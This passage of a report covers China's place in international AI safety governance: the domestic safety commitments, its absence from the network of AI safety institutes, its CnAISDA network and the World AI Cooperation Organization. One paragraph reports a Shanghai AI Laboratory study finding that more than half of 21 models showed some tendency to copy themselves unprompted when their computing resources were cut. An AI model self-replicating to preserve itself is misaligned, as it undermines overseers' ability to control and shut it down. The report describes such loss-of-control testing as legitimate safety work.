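On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese firms, including Huawei and all three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments, endorsed a domestic version called the AI Safety Commitments. It came from the AI Industry Alliance, an industry body that works closely with a think tank under the industry ministry. According to Concordia AI, the firms promised to fund dedicated safety teams, test their models by attacking them as an adversary would, protect their data and infrastructure, and research frontier safety. They also promised to be more transparent and to make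 outside oversight possible. These promises are another reason to doubt that testing itself was the obstacle in Seoul.

The two sets of commitments differ mainly on risk thresholds. Concordia AI found that the Seoul commitments put more emphasis on defining critical thresholds, while the Chinese ones concentrate on a company's procedures. A firm can have a safety team and a testing programme without deciding which test result would make it hold back a model. Both sets are voluntary, but the think tank asked the signatories to send details of their safety teams and evaluation datasets by 15 March 2025. It also encouraged them to share their risk evaluation methods and referred them to the frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which use thresholds.

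### The India summit and the Paris Call

China again joined a broad text in February 2026, when it endorsed a declaration that relied on voluntary measures at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. The United States and Britain also endorsed it, which makes their refusals to sign in Paris look less like a lasting split over summit declarations.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026 was closer to the Seoul texts. Its signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common risk limits, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Neither China nor the United States signed. Only six countries did, so China's absence is much less telling than it was in Seoul, where 27 joined.

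## China and the network of AI safety institutes

Governments left most of the testing of advanced models to their AI safety institutes. China was not a member of the network linking these institutes when the network began work in November 2024, and it was still not on the list of members that Britain published in December 2025.

### How the Network got its members

The Network grew out of the safety testing statement at Bletchley. The parties to that statement, ten countries and the EU, were also the parties to the Seoul Statement of Intent of 21 May 2024, an annex to the Seoul Declaration. In it they stated an ambition to develop "an international network among key partners" to advance the science of AI safety. They said their institutes might exchange evaluations and datasets, share information about what particular models could do, and monitor incidents, but they did not commit to any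 of these steps.

According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), Gina Raimondo launched the Network in Seoul with Germany and Italy as potential members, but in September she and Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, announced that Kenya would take the last place instead. CSIS gives no reason for the change. The UK government recorded that the leaders at Bletchley had said they would look to work with more countries and help developing ones build testing capabilities, and Kenya fits that description. Germany and Italy were still represented indirectly through the EU.

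On 21 November 2024, institutes and government offices from nine countries and the European Commission met in San Francisco to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its mission statement (2024) lists four priorities: research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, common practices for testing it, shared ways of interpreting the tests, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. Members might run joint tests and share the results of their own tests.

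A country outside the Network takes no part in the joint tests and has less influence over how evaluators measure danger. CSIS thought the EU might draw on the Network's work when it wrote detailed rules for frontier models, and that common methods would spare companies from proving a product safe by ten different metrics in ten jurisdictions. If so, Chinese developers who sell abroad may one day have to pass tests that no Chinese institute helped design.

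The loss is easy to exaggerate, though. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) described the Network as more a gathering of separate bodies than a single body. The Network did not set standards and had no secretariat. Access to unreleased models came from agreements between AI companies and individual institutes, chiefly the British and American ones, and the three researchers advised against extending it to the whole Network. Kenya's membership did not give it an unreleased American model to examine, and membership alone would not have given China one.

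### Why China was not a member

China was not in the founding group, but neither was Kenya, which later joined the network. In *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, written in the week of the San Francisco meeting, Elmgren and Guest concluded that not having signed the Seoul text need not keep China out. They also presented the text as one that China had declined to sign, although China was not at the leaders' session that produced it.

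China also had no national institute in November 2024. Kenya and Australia had none either and were still invited, so an institute was not a formal requirement. Having one did not guarantee membership, since India announced an institute in January 2025 and was not a member eleven months later. China's lack of an institute probably mattered because other governments could not tell which Chinese organisation to deal with. *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), published by DigiChina, a Stanford University project that follows Chinese technology policy, judged that the lack of an institute had at least partly kept China out of important technical discussions.

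Elmgren and Guest suggested several reasons why China had not created a national AI safety institute. Beijing and Shanghai had each set up a local body that was seeking promotion to the national level. They also suggested that copying an institution invented by Britain and the United States would look bad for a country that wanted to lead on AI governance, and that it would be embarrassing to build an institute in order to join a Western club and then be refused. The last reason makes the problem circular, because China was waiting for a sign that it would be welcome while the members had no Chinese institute to admit.

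Security was the more serious obstacle. Adan and colleagues pointed out that the special techniques evaluators use to draw out a model's full capabilities could also help a rival build stronger systems. Tests of whether a model can help with cyber attacks or weapons can involve classified information. Companies might also stop volunteering their models if they knew the results would be shared widely.

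But these concerns apply to only part of the Network's work. The same researchers listed information that members could share at very low risk, including how a government had set up its institute, which models it thought worth testing and for what, and how it defined an AI incident. Security is a good reason to exclude China from some meetings, as Britain had done at Bletchley, but a weak reason to exclude it from all of them. Politics was probably the other reason. Some American officials had reportedly opposed China's presence even at Bletchley, and by the time the Network met, Donald Trump had won the US presidential election.

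There is no good evidence that China asked to join or that anyone turned it down. DigiChina reported that observers speculated privately about China's absence and that the back story remained unclear. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), the fullest study of China's own institute, draws on dozens of interviews and mentions neither a request nor a refusal. This is only weak evidence that neither occurred, because the Network had no procedure for applying. The hosts did not invite China to San Francisco, but in September Raimondo said that officials were still working out "who might come in terms of scientists". According to DigiChina, some individual Chinese experts joined part of the meetings.

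Two weeks before the launch, two Chinese academics argued in a China Daily opinion article, *Can't leave China out of AI*, that China had become a maker of international rules and must not be left out of setting norms for AI (Li and Li, 2024). They cited the General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building that China had led and more than 140 countries had supported. But they also wrote that China's absence showed an intention to distance itself from "Global West-centric efforts" to set norms, which is hard to reconcile with their complaint about exclusion. Their better argument is that norms cannot be global without one of the main developers, although the Network's members had promised only technical cooperation.

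### Proposals for partial membership

Adan and colleagues proposed three tiers. Core members would be countries with an established institute or an equivalent. They would vote, lead working groups and see all shared material, so they would need strong cybersecurity. Associate members would join working groups and see some of the material but have no vote. Observers, which could be companies, universities or individuals, would contribute to particular projects.

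China could join the network as an associate, a status the researchers compared to its role at Bletchley. Alternatively, the members could exclude its government but admit Chinese institutions and scientists as observers. The researchers suggested starting with short projects, so that if the cooperation went badly, it would end with the project.

They acknowledged that every new member makes it harder to work on sensitive topics, and that existing members might refuse to deal with a rival at all. Formal tiers can also offend those placed in a lower one, which is a real problem with China because it insists on equality between states. China accepted a partial role at Bletchley, but that lasted two days, whereas a lower tier would be a permanent status without a vote.

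Observer status for individual institutions looks more workable because nobody has to rank a government. It would also put the specialists who run tests in contact with each other, which was the Network's purpose. American rules could still limit participation. The United States has since placed export restrictions on the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory and one of the obvious candidates.

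### The Chinese counterpart

Chinese organisations were already doing much of what a safety institute does. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a survey by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, identified five of them. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, ran a platform for evaluating models. Shanghai AI Laboratory had built a benchmark that included tests of whether models help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. A national standards committee, TC260, was writing AI safety standards, while a Tsinghua University institute and the Beijing Academy specialised in international contacts.

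In July 2024, Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, publicly called for a Chinese institute that could join the growing network abroad. The same month, the Communist Party's leadership decided to set up a system for supervising AI safety but did not mention an institute. By September, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences was showing a slide at the UN about a Chinese network that would do roughly the same job.

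CnAISDA, launched at a side event in Paris, has eight founding members:

- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence
- CAICT
- the China Center for Information Industry Development, also under the industry ministry
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- Peking University
- Shanghai AI Laboratory
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- Tsinghua University

Neither of the two local bodies that had been competing for national status is on the list. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, told an audience in Paris that China had chosen a network over a single institute so that everyone could take part, according to Tsinghua CISS. Singer and colleagues interpreted the choice as a way for the government to avoid picking a winner. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* described a loose network with no secretariat or executive body, and suggested that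 Beijing had not decided what it wanted. These explanations are largely compatible. Canada, France and India also built their counterparts out of existing institutions.

Fu said that China had established the network "with government support". Concordia AI noted soon afterwards that no government representative had publicly endorsed it, although state media covered the launch widely. Singer and colleagues found the claim credible but could not establish which part of the government backed the network. They thought it might be the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency. Two of the eight members belong to a ministry, and a body that announced itself as China's representative at an international summit without permission would not have lasted long. The network therefore very likely has some official approval, though such approval is not necessarily a mandate.

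CnAISDA proposed in Paris that the UN be the central platform for governance and that safety institutes lead exchanges on common risks. The English version of its proposals also calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. This is close to the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which China had not joined nine months earlier. The Chinese version is weaker, calling only for early warning about such systems and not mentioning thresholds. The association's name also puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

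Doubts about CnAISDA are mainly about testing. Britain gave its institute £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. Singer and colleagues could find no dedicated staff, research team or budget at CnAISDA in mid-2025, and its listed telephone number and address were at Tsinghua. Its website was only in English, which suggests it was meant for foreigners. The researchers concluded that CnAISDA's main function was to represent China abroad, and that Beijing supported it mostly because it wanted to take part in global discussions.

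The association's members can test models, whether or not the association itself can. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes a Shanghai AI Laboratory study of whether AI agents would copy themselves without being told to, for instance when someone reduced their computing resources. More than half of the 21 models showed some tendency to do so. The British institute was founded to run loss-of-control tests like this one.

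Other Chinese evaluations measure different things. CAICT's platform checks for gender bias, violent content and offences against "public order and morality". *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), on that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai, found that people close to Chinese regulators still understood safety mainly as security and control of information. A Chinese safety certificate could therefore mean little to a British evaluator worried about biological weapons.

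Since Paris, CnAISDA's public activity has consisted mostly of meetings, which is useful work for a go-between but did not require a laboratory. It hosted the first plenary on AI safety at the World AI Conference in July 2025, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned that AI could help people misuse chemical, biological and nuclear materials, as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reported. It also reissued the Chinese companies' safety commitments there, with slightly more on frontier risks and international cooperation. DeepSeek had endorsed the first version but was missing from the second, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. A year later CnAISDA organised a closed-door dialogue in Shanghai on evaluation and standards for frontier AI, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety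 and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026).

### The Network since Paris

While China was acquiring a rough equivalent of an AI safety institute, Britain and the United States, which had created the first ones, were dropping the word "safety" from the names of theirs. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and in June the US Commerce Department turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, keeping many of its functions. The American institute had been the Network's first chair. The United States had committed $11 million to the Network, including $3.8 million through its foreign aid agency, which the Trump administration largely dismantled.

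The Network was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, and Britain took over as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the Network's purpose as building a shared scientific understanding of how to measure advanced AI, and lists the same ten members as at the first meeting in San Francisco. Individual Chinese experts attended that first meeting, which appears to be the only documented Chinese participation in the Network.

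The change could in principle help China, because measurement methods are among the less sensitive things to share and the British institute has been more willing than the American one to talk to Chinese counterparts. British institute staff met the Beijing institute in October 2024, and Singapore has worked with the Beijing Academy on testing models by attacking them. But the United States is still a member, and Singer and colleagues saw very little American interest in dealing with CnAISDA.

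Chinese specialists are still asking for technical links. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposed in March 2026 that countries explore ways to recognise each other's evaluation results. Several people whom Graylin and colleagues met in Shanghai that July favoured an international standard for safety evaluations, modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency and possibly under the UN. Either arrangement would give China much of what the Network offers its members without requiring China to join.

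### Channels outside the Network

Chinese scientists have found it much easier to contribute to the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. The report was planned at Bletchley, and Britain commissioned it from Yoshua Bengio, according to the UK government's *"State of the Science" Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). For the first full edition, published in January 2025, Zeng Yi sat on the expert advisory panel, Zhang Ya-Qin was a senior adviser, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was one of the writers.

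The second edition of the International AI Safety Report came out on 3 February 2026. Singer and Munga (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, called it the largest global collaboration on AI safety to date. Xu (2026), in *Experts examine AI's potential risks*, reported that more than 30 countries and organisations, including China, nominated or supported experts for it. The report probably avoided the Network's difficulties because its writers review existing research. They do not need to reveal how a government tests a model for weapons knowledge, and a Chinese adviser sees little that China could not already read in journals.

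Britain and China also held their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI, in Beijing on 20 May 2025. It was led by Sun Xiaobo, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, and Chris Jones, the British Foreign Office's director for international science and technology. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* lists officials from four other Chinese ministries and agencies, but none from either country's safety institute. China's summary mentioned the "healthy, safe, and orderly development" of AI and help for developing countries. Britain had not published an account when Concordia AI wrote, so it is unclear whether the two sides discussed frontier risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* also reported that China and the United States started a new AI dialogue in May 2026.

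China's most ambitious project is its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in July 2025. Xi repeated the proposal at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that autumn. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organisation is based. *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (Caixin Global, 2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body outside the UN system, although the UN Secretary-General attended the signing. The founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia, but no major Western democracy. Caixin Global and Graylin and colleagues name a dozen of the founders, none of which belongs to the Network.

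Beijing prefers to work through the UN, but Ma Zhaoxu, a vice foreign minister, said in September 2025 that the separate body could complement the UN's own panel and dialogue on AI. Critics suspect that China wants to set standards and make poorer countries dependent on its technology before the UN agrees on anything binding. Graylin and colleagues agreed with the critics about the intent but thought the programme itself was close to what the UN was planning.

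That programme has little to do with testing frontier models. Xi announced 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries, and cooperation centres with the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. The organisation therefore does not replace the Network, although it gives China the founding role it lacked there. Graylin and colleagues advised outsiders not to boycott the organisation and suggested that they consider observer status. Adan and colleagues had suggested the same status for Chinese institutions in the Network.
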